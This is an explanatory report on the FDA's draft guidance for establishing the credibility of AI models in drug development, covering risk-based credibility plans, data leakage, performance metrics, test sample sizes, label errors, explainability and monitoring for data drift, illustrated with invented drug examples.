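| Training | Learning method and settings; steps to stop the model memorising its data; any pre-trained model and the data behind it; software versions | Whether the developers started from a model trained on hospital records |
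| Evaluation | Source and independence of the test data; accuracy of the reference method; fit with the context of use; performance, uncertainty and limitations | Whether the test participants resemble those in the new trial |

The FDA may request minimal information in these categories for certain low-risk models, but everything in them and more for high-risk models. It also wants performance criteria to be stricter and more fully described for high-risk models than for low-risk ones.

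A sponsor can fill in every part of the plan without testing its model thoroughly. Suppose one sponsor tests Drug A's model on 40 participants from a single hospital, and another tests a similar model on 4,000 participants from ten hospitals. If the plan required a gradation for the number and range of test participants, the first sponsor would have to record a low level beside a high-risk grade. The draft does not require one, so a reviewer has to notice the problem unaided.

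### Which factors suit a trained model

Much of the V&V 40 list applies to AI with little change. Any program can have bugs, and staff can enter the wrong values. The sponsor of Drug A has to decide how many test participants it needs and how much they should vary in age and kidney function. It also has to know how accurately the trial staff recorded reactions, compare the model's predictions with what happened, and judge whether the test resembles the planned use.

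The factors that depend on equations are harder to apply to a neural network. The rib-plate software could be compared with an exact solution, but a network that predicts reactions to Drug A can't be, because it has no governing equation for the reaction. Programmers can check that the software multiplies the network's weights correctly, but correct arithmetic will still produce a wrong prediction if the network learned the wrong pattern.

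The factor for simplifying assumptions also changes. An engineer can stretch a piece of titanium to check whether it behaves as the equations assume, but the weights in a network rarely correspond to anything a physician could measure in a patient. The sponsor therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

Researchers have already adapted the list for models that don't fit it. Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues (2023) kept its overall structure in *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, which covers a simulation of tuberculosis treatments. They planned to replace the mesh and solver checks with others, such as whether a solution exists and is unique, and how the outputs respond to the inputs.

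Some models need both kinds of test. Scuoppo and colleagues ran 63 slow simulations of each patient's aorta, trained a fast statistical model to imitate them, and used it to make 10,000 predictions. If the simulation was wrong about a patient, a fast model that matched it perfectly would be wrong too. A sponsor using this approach would have to check the simulation's mesh and equations, test how closely the fast model matches the simulation, and compare the final predictions with real patients.

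AI also needs factors that V&V 40 lacks, such as the independence of the test data and the quality of the labels. A sponsor could write gradations for these, as device makers do under the 2023 guidance. An invented one for the labels in Drug A's test data might be:

- Level a: one physician decides from the records whether each participant had the reaction.
- Level b: two physicians decide independently, and the sponsor reports how often they agree.
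- Level c: a third physician, who hasn't seen the model's predictions, also settles every disagreement.

### The objection that the draft is too vague

The main complaint about the draft is that it asks for more evidence as risk rises without giving levels or thresholds. According to The Pharma Letter's *Drugmakers call for clarity as FDA reviews AI use in drug development*, commenters broadly supported a structured framework but warned that key elements were too vague to be workable. In a podcast, *Navigating FDA's 2025 AI Guidance* (Mason and Dolinsky, 2025), the lawyer Kyle Dolinsky counted 113 comments received by the FDA by late August 2025 and found three recurring themes: requests for more examples, the lack of specific advice on generative AI, and uncertainty about models from outside suppliers.

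CHPA (2025), the US trade association for non-prescription medicine makers, asked for a tiered framework or decision tree with examples of low-, medium- and high-risk models. It also wanted examples of how much a sponsor must disclose about a model's development, data and validation. These requests are modest, since the FDA could meet them without setting a universal error limit.

*Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy pointed out that the FDA's examples concern risk to patients, not risk to the information behind a regulatory decision. The examples therefore give little help to a sponsor whose model replaces a trial's control group. The Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development methods, asked the FDA to clarify the risk matrix.

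BIO, the biotechnology trade group, proposed that sponsors of models with little or no risk should not have to submit a credibility plan or report. That would save work on trivial uses, but the sponsor proposes the risk grade, and a blanket exemption would remove the document the FDA could use to check it. A one-page statement of the question, the context of use and the reasons for the grade would take little work and still let the FDA check the grade.

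Clearer levels alone would not solve the problem of models bought from outside suppliers. A small drug company may buy a model from a vendor that treats the training data and design as trade secrets. If the use is high-risk, the FDA may ask for all of that information, and the company remains responsible for the model even though it can't provide the details. BIO asked the agency to find ways to obtain them while protecting the vendor's secrets. The same problem could arise with a commercial language model, because the draft asks sponsors to specify the data used for pre-training.

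### Settling the amount in early meetings

The FDA settles the details case by case. A sponsor can bring an outline of its plan to an early meeting and write the detailed version afterwards. The FDA also offers several ways to consult it outside its usual formal meetings. The sponsor of Drug A could approach a centre for innovation in clinical trials, and the manufacturer of Drug B could use a programme for new manufacturing technology. Both companies can also ask whether to submit the final credibility report or keep it on file for inspectors.

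There is a good case for this approach. How much error is acceptable depends on its consequences, so one percentage could not suit both a discharge decision and a vial camera. The FDA's device guidance also does not specify how much credibility a submission needs, though it uses gradations. Dolinsky adds that useful examples have to be specific, which makes them less relevant to other cases, and that too many would make the guidance less useful as general advice. An early meeting can also prevent an expensive mistake, such as building a development programme around a model that the FDA later finds inadequate.

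But meetings help one sponsor at a time. If the FDA tells one company that a discharge model needs test data from several hospitals, a competitor planning a similar trial may not find out. Different review teams could also ask for different amounts of evidence for similar uses. PhRMA asked the agency to share what it learns across its meeting programmes so that decisions are consistent. Both PhRMA and BIO wanted to know when a sponsor should meet the agency. The timing matters because a data collection plan is easiest to change before collection starts, but the sponsor may know little then about how the model will perform.

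Some sponsors may never have such a meeting. For safety monitoring after approval, the FDA acknowledges that some uses of AI fall outside its meeting options, and it allows companies to complete all seven steps without consulting it first. Companies can discuss AI with the FDA through its programme for new drug-safety technology, but the programme does not give advice on complying with the monitoring rules. These companies have to decide how much evidence is enough using the draft alone, and an inspector may disagree years later.

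Meetings are therefore a reasonable way to set the performance threshold for a particular model, but they don't replace published gradations. In the rib-plate study, gradations did not stop Park and Lee from setting a low target. But Park and Lee published each level they chose beside the highest one available, so any reader can see that they tested under only one condition. The FDA could publish similar gradations for test data, labels and human review, and still leave the choice of level to the meeting.

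## Testing a trained model and deciding whether the evidence is enough

Once the sponsor and the FDA have discussed the plan, the sponsor runs the finished model on new data and compares its output with what happened. The FDA gives no figures for this test, so the numbers for Drug A in this section are invented.

### Keeping the test data separate

If the test data overlap with the development data, the FDA wants the sponsor to explain the overlap. Overlap can cause leakage, which means the model receives information about the test cases before the test. The model then looks more accurate than it will be on new patients.

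Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used public datasets about Parkinson's disease to measure how much a model's score rises when the same people appear in both the training data and the test data. One dataset has 195 voice recordings from 32 people. If researchers split the recordings at random, most people's voices end up in both sets, so a model can score well partly by recognising the speaker. The random split gave an AUROC of 0.892. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the researchers kept all of each person's recordings in either the training data or the test data, the AUROC fell to 0.780.

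Another dataset has one blood sample from each of 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per sample. With so many measurements and so few people, some measurements will differ between patients and healthy controls by chance. The researchers first chose the measurements that best separated patients from controls among all 59 people, then set some people aside for testing. The chosen measurements therefore happened to work for the test people too, and the AUROC was 0.998. When the researchers chose measurements using only the training people, the AUROC was 0.711.

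Testing a model on patients whose data was also used to train it can inflate its measured performance by very different amounts. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) reports that splitting heartbeats at random, instead of by patient, raised a model's measured sensitivity to one type of abnormal beat from 9.7% to 90.0%. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on one of a patient's eyes and testing on the other added only 1.2 percentage points to the AUROC. A reviewer therefore can't correct a suspect result by subtracting a standard amount.

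Leakage can also come from the inputs. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital using only diagnosis codes, which staff finalise after the patient has left or died. Its AUROC was 0.976, and the strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest and brain death. Of 92 published studies that used the same hospital's data to predict events during a stay, 37 relied on such codes. For Drug A, the equivalent would be a "baseline" laboratory value that staff corrected after the reaction had started.

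Even splitting data by patient may not be enough if the training and test patients come from the same hospitals. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined data for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. One pair of training and test sets had no patients in common, but every hospital in the test set had also supplied training slides. Each hospital has its own stains and scanners, so a model could learn to recognise their effects on the slides and then do worse at a new hospital. This supports the FDA's suggestion to take test data from a different trial or health care system.

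Reusing the test data is another form of leakage. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled comparisons on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the inputs using the test data, which textbooks warn against, changed the AUROC by no more than 0.005. Trying several versions of a model on the test data and reporting the best one raised the AUROC by 0.04 on average. Roth used tables of independent records, so these figures don't apply to repeated recordings of the same people.

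PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft European rule for medicine factories that would apply to a system like Drug B's camera, has detailed safeguards against such reuse. It calls for manufacturers to restrict access to the test data, record how many times they use them, and keep staff who have seen them from training the model. If a company is too small for that, someone who has seen the data may work on the training only alongside a colleague who hasn't. The EMA was still collecting expert advice on the annex in mid-2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

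Published studies often contain little that helps reviewers spot leakage. The review *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* found that only 3 of 60 studies mentioned or addressed leakage. Most of the studies split the drug pairs at random, so the same drug could appear in both training and test data.

### Measuring performance

To score the model, the sponsor needs a reference standard, the method that establishes the right answer for each test case. For Drug A, this is the trial staff's record of who had the reaction. Suppose the test data cover 2,500 participants in earlier trials, all of whom stayed in hospital and 50 of whom had the reaction.

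| Model's classification | Had the reaction | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 45 | 490 | 535 |
| Low risk | 5 | 1,960 | 1,965 |
| Total | 50 | 2,450 | 2,500 |

The FDA's list of possible performance measures includes these:

- Sensitivity is the share of participants with the reaction whom the model classifies as high-risk: 45 of 50, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of participants without the reaction whom it classifies as low-risk: 1,960 of 2,450, or 80%.
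- Positive predictive value is the share of high-risk participants who have the reaction: 45 of 535, or 8.4%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of low-risk participants who don't have it: 1,960 of 1,965, or 99.75%.

The negative predictive value matters most for Drug A because the low-risk participants will go home. About 0.25% of them will have the reaction at home. Overall accuracy is misleading because a rule that sent everyone home would be right for 98% of participants, compared with 80% for the model, but would miss all 50 reactions.

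Predictive values depend on how common the reaction is. If 5% of participants in the new trial have it instead of 2%, then at the same sensitivity and specificity, 0.65% of the low-risk group would react at home.

AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off the sponsor chooses, so it can't show how many false positives and false negatives to expect. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) tested a model on images of blood cells from 28 people who were not in the training data. The AUROC was 0.88 and the sensitivity 90%, but the specificity was 67%, so the model flagged a third of the normal cells as leukaemia.

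Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 participants a risk of 2%, about 20 of them should have the reaction. A model that predicts double everyone's true risk still ranks people in the right order, so its AUROC is unaffected even though its calibration is poor. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Ullah and colleagues reduced this error from 0.275 to 0.029 by adjusting one model's scores after training. An average gap of 2.9 percentage points would still be far too large for Drug A, where the decision may depend on tenths of a percentage point.

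### Confidence intervals and subgroups

The sensitivity of 90% is based on 50 reactions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The estimated risk in the low-risk group is based on 5 reactions and has an interval of 0.08% to 0.59%, so the true risk could be more than twice the estimate.

These intervals treat each participant as one independent observation. If a dataset has many recordings per person, counting each recording separately makes the interval too narrow. The guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 segments of EEG-like signals from 30 people. Accuracy on people outside the training data was 71% overall but ranged from 50% to 95% across individuals. Treating all 600 segments as independent would give a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

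Developers with little data often use cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts and test on each part after training on the others. Roth found that the usual 95% intervals from this method contained the true value only 55% of the time. A separate test set avoids the overlap between training sets that contributes to this error.

Good average results can also hide a group in which the model does badly. Under the draft annex, PIC/S expects manufacturers to divide the test data into relevant subgroups, each large enough for a reliable result, and allows different acceptance criteria for different subgroups. Suppose the test includes 1,500 of Drug A's low-risk participants, 10% of whom have kidney disease, and none of the 1,500 reacts. The result for the whole group is reassuring, but seeing no reactions among the 150 people with kidney disease rules out only risks above about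 2% for them.

### Testing the physician and the model together

If a physician can overrule the model, the sponsor should also test the physician and the model together. The sponsor could show physicians the records of past participants with the model's classifications, then note whom they would send home. The sensitivity and specificity of these final decisions matter more than the model's own.

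A good model makes few errors for the physicians to catch, so their catch rate is hard to estimate. In the example, the model misses 5 of the 50 reactions. If the physicians catch 3 of those 5, their catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. The sponsor could add more cases that the model got wrong, but physicians who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic. The experiments on automation bias suggest that in a clinic they would accept some bad advice. A fair test therefore needs many cases that the model got right, and physicians who don't know how many errors to expect.

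PIC/S allows a manufacturer to test a model less when an operator makes the decision. It then expects the manufacturer to monitor the operator's training and performance and, depending on the risk, to have every output reviewed. This is reasonable only if the manufacturer knows how often operators catch the model's errors, and measuring that also requires a test.

### Deriving the acceptance criterion from harm

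The FDA doesn't explain how to choose acceptance criteria. For Drug A, the sponsor can derive one by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let C be the cost of keeping one participant in hospital for the day, and let L be the extra harm if a reaction happens at home instead of in hospital, measured in the same units. For a participant with risk *p*:

- keeping the participant in hospital costs C
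- sending the participant home costs *p* × L on average

Discharge is justified when *p* × L is less than C, so *p* must be below C/L. If L = 500C, *p* must be below 1/500, or 0.2%.

The model in the table narrowly misses this limit. Sending its 1,965 low-risk participants home would save 1,965C, but the 5 reactions at home would cost 2,500C. With the same specificity and reaction rate, the model would need a sensitivity of about 92% to meet the limit. If 5% of participants had the reaction, it would need 97%. The required sensitivity depends on how common the reaction is, so a fixed sensitivity target can't replace a limit on the risk at home.

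Choosing L involves a value judgement. In the earlier example, having the reaction at home instead of in hospital adds 9 percentage points to the risk of death. If death is the only harm that counts, setting L = 500C means counting one death as being as bad as about 5,600 days in hospital. Someone who considers a death ten times worse than that would set the limit at 0.02%.

What belongs in C is also debatable. Because the sponsor saves the price of the bed while the participant faces the danger, an ethics committee could reasonably count only what the participant gains by going home, such as a free day. That would make C smaller and the limit stricter.

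C/L is a limit on each participant's risk, whereas a test measures the average risk of a group. Suppose 1,950 participants each have a risk of 0.05% and another 15 each have a risk of 10%. The average is about 0.13%, so the group passes even though 15 people who should have stayed go home. To find them, the sponsor needs good calibration at low risks and separate results for subgroups.

PIC/S sets a different minimum for factories, requiring the criterion to be at least as strict as the performance of the process the model replaces. This suits Drug B, because the manufacturer can measure how well its existing inspection works. For Drug A, the same rule would rule out any model that sends people home, because everyone currently stays in hospital and so no reactions happen at home. The C/L method allows some added danger in return for a benefit, so it needs a stronger ethical justification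 than the PIC/S rule does.

The sponsor should set any criterion before the test, so that it can't move the cut-off or redefine success after seeing the results. PIC/S wants manufacturers to approve both the criteria and the test plan in advance, and to justify leaving out any test data.

### How many participants the test needs

Suppose the sponsor follows *n* low-risk participants and none has the reaction. If their true risk were *p*, the chance of seeing no reactions would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below *p*, the sponsor needs enough participants to make that chance 5% or less. The same formula works for sensitivity, with missed reactions in place of reactions at home.

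| Claim, at 95% confidence | Needed with no failures | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after discharge is below 1% | 299 discharged participants | 473 |
| Risk after discharge is below 0.2% | 1,497 discharged participants | About 2,370 |
| Sensitivity is at least 95% | 59 reactions | 93 |

If 2% of participants have the reaction, the sponsor needs about 2,950 participants to observe 59 reactions on average, and about 3,500 for a 90% chance of observing at least 59. The sponsor can run the test on past trials in which everyone stayed in hospital by counting as "discharged" the participants who would have gone home under the model.

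A good model may still fail a test that only just meets these minimums. If the true risk at home is 0.1%, half the limit, the chance of seeing no reactions among 1,497 participants is only 22%. A sponsor with a good model should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few reactions.

Most early trials are far too small for this. Suppose the earlier trials of Drug A had 600 participants in total, of whom 12 had the reaction. If the model identified all 12, the sponsor could claim only that its sensitivity is above 78%. If the low-risk group had about 470 participants and none had the reaction, the sponsor could claim only that the group's risk is below 0.64%, which is more than three times the limit.

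A sponsor could collect 59 reactions from several trials and measure sensitivity on those alone. It would still need participants who had no reaction to measure specificity, and reactions from trials of a similar drug may have different warning signs. It could instead run the model during the new trial without acting on the results. The test data would come from the right population, but every participant would have to stay in hospital for another trial.

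The test must include more participants when the reaction is rarer. If 0.5% of participants react, it takes about 11,800 participants to observe 59 reactions. But if fewer than 0.2% react, the average risk is below the limit, and the sponsor may be able to send everyone home without using a model.

A sponsor could object that 95% confidence is too strict, because the C/L rule only compares average costs. Di Francesco and colleagues estimated a miss rate of about 1.6% from 60 weld images with no errors, which corresponds to 1/(*n* + 2). The same formula would put the estimated risk for Drug A just below 0.2% after 499 low-risk participants with no reactions. It assumes that, before the test, every risk from 0 to 100% was equally likely. A model with a true risk of exactly 0.2% would have a 37% chance of passing this smaller test, compared with 5% under the stricter rule. The stricter rule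 is easier to defend for a life-threatening reaction, but the smaller test might be enough if the harm were mild.

### Errors in the reference standard

All these calculations assume that the records of who had the reaction are correct. If staff recorded only 80% of reactions, the sponsor would need 1,871 low-risk participants with no recorded reactions, instead of 1,497, to support the same claim. If staff wrongly recorded a reaction in 1 of every 500 participants who had none, they would record about three false reactions among 1,497 people. Even a perfect model would then have about a 95% chance of failing a test that allows no recorded reactions.

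For this reason, the FDA asks sponsors to summarise how well the reference method performs. PIC/S suggests that several experts check the labels independently, or that the manufacturer check them with validated equipment or laboratory tests. For Drug B, the manufacturer could weigh the test vials.

Wrong labels also affect what a model learns. The eye dataset that Ullah and colleagues used has one set of diagnoses for each patient, and many developers had copied it to both eyes. But on average across the diseases, 44% of affected patients had the disease in only one eye. When the researchers trained a model on labels taken from doctors' notes about each eye, its AUROC for damage caused by high blood pressure rose from 0.748 to 0.900.

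Some label problems remain even if staff record everything accurately. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three problems: records that are inaccurate, records that accurately describe the wrong thing, and records that cover only some of the relevant people. The records for Drug A could have the second problem. In earlier trials, nurses may have noticed early signs in some participants and treated them before the reaction developed. The records correctly show no reaction, but these people might have had one at home. The model would learn to classify them as safe, and the test would count that classification as correct. More records from the same trials would not reveal the mistake. The sponsor would have to look for early treatment in the nursing notes and count those participants separately.

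### Explanations as evidence

Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP, for example, takes the difference between a participant's predicted risk and the average prediction, and divides it among inputs such as age or a liver enzyme level. In the draft annex, PIC/S asks manufacturers to record the features behind each decision, using SHAP or similar tools where applicable, and to review those features before approving the test results.

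Such a review can reveal that a model relies on the wrong information. If "brain death" appears near the top of a list of predictors of death, the model is using information that is available only once the outcome is known. A heat map of the image could show whether Drug B's camera depended on the background behind the vials instead of the liquid.

Lists of important predictors are harder to interpret when the inputs look reasonable. In one model studied by Ramadan and colleagues, a minor injury to the surface of the eye was the 17th most important predictor. The researchers suggest that clinicians may record such small problems when a patient is otherwise stable, but the ranking couldn't confirm this. A list of voice features from the Parkinson's recordings might likewise look medically sensible even if the model was using them partly to recognise the speaker.

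Mukundan and colleagues identify a more basic limit, which is that two accounts of an unobserved cause can fit all the recorded data equally well, and no amount of data of the same kind can show which is true. A high SHAP value for a liver enzyme shows that the model uses it, but not that the enzyme causes the reaction or that the link will hold in the new trial. Explanations can therefore be a reason to reject a model that passed its test, but they can't make up for a test that was too small.

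### When credibility falls short

If the sponsor or the FDA decides that the evidence isn't enough for the model's risk, the draft gives five possible responses.

| Response | Example for Drug A | What the sponsor still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Add other evidence to lower the model's influence | Require a normal blood test six hours after the dose | The blood test catches reactions that the model misses |
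| Test more rigorously or add development data | Enlarge the test, or retrain the model on more participants | The retrained model passes on fresh test data |
| Add controls that reduce the risk | Phone participants at home and keep an ambulance ready | Help arrives soon enough to limit the harm |
| Change the modelling approach | Replace the neural network with a simple scorecard | The new model passes its own test |
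| Reject or revise the context of use | Keep everyone with kidney disease in hospital | Staff follow the narrower rule |

Retraining is the response most likely to cause leakage. A sponsor that looks at the 5 missed reactions, adjusts the model and repeats the test on the same participants has used the test data for development. The second result may overstate the model's performance, so a high-risk model needs new test participants after each retraining. Where reactions are rare, collecting enough new cases could take years.

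Controls can change the acceptance criterion. If phone calls and an ambulance halved the extra harm from a reaction at home, L would fall from 500C to 250C and the limit would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%. The sponsor would then need 748 instead of 1,497 low-risk participants with no reactions. The cost of the controls would reduce the saving from each discharge, so the limit would be slightly below 0.4%.

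A sponsor can revise the context of use without excluding a whole group. PIC/S recommends considering an "undecided" result when a model's confidence is very low. For Drug A, participants with an undecided result could stay in hospital. The sponsor would have to report how many there were, because a model can achieve excellent results by classifying only the easy cases.

The first response is the easiest to abuse, because a lower influence rating reduces the risk grade and therefore the amount of testing. A model that failed as high-risk could then pass as medium-risk without any improvement. The argument for allowing it is that patients depend on the whole procedure, and a mediocre model with a good second check may be safer than a good model alone. Dunn and Beltran likewise argue that the authority to support a decision belongs to the complete decision system, and that changing any part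 of it can alter how much reliance is justified, even if the model performs as before.

The C/L limit helps to distinguish a change that makes the procedure safer from one that only relaxes the standard. It applies to the people who go home after all the checks, so it stays at 0.2% however many checks the sponsor adds. Suppose the model alone would leave a risk of 0.1% and the blood test catches half of the reactions that the model misses. The risk at home falls to 0.05%. The sponsor still needs 1,497 participants with no reactions to support its claim, but its chance of getting that result rises from 22% to 47% because the procedure is safer.

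The sponsor would be evading the test if it added the blood test, lowered the model's influence rating and then accepted a weaker result for the model without testing the two together. The blood test might miss the same reactions that the model misses, so a reviewer could require a test of the combined procedure before accepting the lower rating.

*Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes* (Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a prognostic score that lets a randomised trial enrol fewer patients. A sponsor can lower the model's influence gradually by choosing a smaller reduction in enrolment, which makes the trial less dependent on the score. The team, three of whose four members work at Unlearn.AI, rates the model's influence as low if the reduction is small and high if it is large.

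Smith and colleagues also recommend a check partway through the trial, while nobody on the team knows who is receiving the drug. Suppose the sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 between score and outcome, and so enrols 25% fewer patients. If the true correlation is 0.3, a trial designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect has only about an 84% chance. The check could reveal the lower correlation in time to enrol more patients. They rate the consequence of a wrong decision as low because the sponsor bears the risk of a failed trial, although patients also lose if the trial misses a useful drug's effect.

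## When the data change after validation

A test shows how a model performs on the people, equipment and procedures that the test data came from. If any of these change later, the result may no longer hold, even though nobody has altered the model. The FDA uses the term "data drift" for a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data.

Drift can't affect an analysis that is already finished, and the FDA notes that it typically assesses AI on data fixed at one point in time. The risk is greater when a model stays in use, as with Drug B's camera, which could inspect vials for ten years. But drift could affect even Drug A's model on its first day of use, because its training data come from earlier trials.

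The FDA wants sponsors to monitor the performance of models in continuing use, as often as the risk requires, and to decide beforehand what would trigger a new test. It hasn't settled how they should do this. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on AI in medical devices, the agency acknowledged that tests on past data are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions, and asked what should trigger a closer look.

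### Three kinds of change

The inputs can change (covariate shift), the outcome can become more or less common (label shift), or the relationship between inputs and outcome can change (concept drift). *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists common causes in medicine, including ageing populations, new equipment and new clinical practices. The examples in this table are invented.

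| What changes | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | The new trial enrols older participants | A lamp on the production line grows dimmer |
| How common the outcome is | 5% of participants have the reaction instead of 2% | A worn nozzle underfills more vials |
| The relation between them | Clinics start treating a high enzyme level before the dose, so it no longer signals danger | A new supplier's vials have thicker glass, so the same visible level means less liquid |

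A change in the inputs does no harm if the model's predictions are accurate for the new inputs too. If the earlier trials of Drug A included many older people, enrolling more of them may not matter. A dim lamp is more worrying if all the training images were brightly lit.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* is a study of children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels. Serious bulges in the heart's arteries occurred in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another. Because of this difference in outcome frequency, the predicted risks were wrong until the researchers adjusted the model's baseline.

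Concept drift can do more damage. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre reorganised its staff, basic models trained before the change had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, worse than chance, while models trained after it reached 0.72 to 0.77. Adding operational data to an old model raised its AUROC on the later calls to 0.715. A model may therefore perform better under drift if its inputs include whatever is changing.

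Several changes often happen at once. For example, American hospitals' switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes could change both a model's inputs and the definition of the outcome.

### The same model when the condition is rarer

As with Drug A's predictive values, a change in how common the outcome is can make a model's answers less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Here a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 people in two settings.

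| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 18 |
| False positive results | 90 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 90 of 180, or 50% | 18 of 116, or about 16% |
| Negative results that are wrong | 10 of 820, or 1.2% | 2 of 884, or 0.2% |

With *p* as the share of people who have the condition, the general formula is:

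chance that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A rarer condition can help or hurt, depending on how people use the output. At 2%, a drug-safety team that investigates every positive result would waste far more time, while a trial that sends people home after a negative result would be safer.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they can change. If the condition has become rarer because severe cases now go to another hospital, the remaining cases may be mild and harder to detect, in which case sensitivity will fall too.

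### How much performance models have lost

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured how fast models age. They predicted which mental health patients would attempt suicide within a year, using records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston from 2005 onwards. They trained models on data up to a given year, tested them on later patients, and expressed the loss as a share of a new model's advantage over guesswork:

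relative loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

On patients from 2020, a model built from all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, and one built from records up to only 2015 had 0.824. The older model had lost about a sixth of the newer model's advantage over chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5 (0.064 out of 0.388). Averaged over many years, models that pooled all past records lost 5% in two years and 12% in eight. Models trained on a single year's records lost more than 17% in eight years.

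The researchers also tested the models at Duke University's hospitals. On patients from the same year as the training data, the models did slightly better there than in Boston, so moving a model to a new site doesn't always reduce its performance. But when single-year models were two years old, their performance at Duke had fallen by 11.5%.

Their own method, ADAPT, treats the future as some mixture of past and present patterns and minimises the error under the worst plausible mixture. In Boston, its performance fell by 2.6% over two years and 7.7% over eight. Another cautious method's performance fell by only 5.2% over eight years, but mainly because its models were poor from the start. A sponsor who reports only a small decline could be hiding the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, could fall outside the mixtures ADAPT allows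 for.

These figures measure only how well the models rank patients. Calibration, the accuracy of the predicted risks themselves, often worsens first. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury, in which the predicted risks became less accurate while the ranking remained stable. For Drug A, poor calibration would be more dangerous than poor ranking, because the sponsor sends people home when their predicted risk is below a fixed limit.

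*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* shows that a model's predictions may become unreliable with little warning. The researchers applied an unaltered model to 152 later patients. Neither the six inputs nor the frequency of thirst had changed significantly, and the AUROC was still 0.88. But the calibration slope was 0.58, well below the ideal value of 1, which means the predictions were too extreme. The model also overestimated risk on average. With only 152 patients, the researchers could have missed a modest change in the inputs. A low slope can also result from a model fitting its training data too closely, rather than from changes over time.

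Results from other studies are mixed. In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, the AUROC of a model predicting cancer patients' uncertainty about their illness fell from 0.724 on patients from the training period to 0.663 on later patients at the same centre. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model for early prediction*, the AUROC of a model predicting irregular heartbeat after heart surgery changed by only 0.029 on 184 later patients, but the model's calibration slope rose from 1.08 to 1.40.

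A model can also be more stable than the individual associations it relies on. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* covers intensive care patients in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 changed significantly between the earlier and later years, even after adjustment for other factors. A model that combined the characteristics still ranked later patients well by risk of death, because the changes partly cancelled out. It predicted too many deaths overall, which the researchers could correct by resetting the baseline risk.

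These studies show no standard rate of decline, so a sponsor can't set an expiry date for a model in advance and has to keep measuring its performance.

### How monitoring works

Under the draft Annex 22, PIC/S expects manufacturers to monitor a model's performance and inputs and to detect changes such as different lighting. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the EMA (2026) expected a final version by the end of the year. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a draft.

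A manufacturer monitors inputs by comparing recent data with a reference set from the time of the test. For Drug B, it could do this without weighing any vials. It would take 200 reference images and 200 recent ones and calculate how far apart the two groups are. It would then shuffle all 400 images into two random groups, measure the distance again, and repeat this 999 times. If the random groups are almost never as far apart as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, and the system raises an alarm.

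Monitoring calibration and error does require knowing the actual outcomes. Suppose a model's predictions for each month's patients add up to 20 cases of nausea after surgery, but the hospital records 25, 26, 24 and 27 cases in four successive months. Chance can easily move a monthly count by 9 in either direction, so no single month is clear evidence of a problem. But the excess over the four months adds up to 22 cases, and chance would rarely produce more than about 18. Engineers call a chart of this running total a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

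Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real problem. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%, and staff who get many false alarms may stop investigating them. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) presents a CUSUM whose limit keeps the chance of a false alarm low over the whole monitoring period. In a test on a locked model for nausea and vomiting after surgery, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic.

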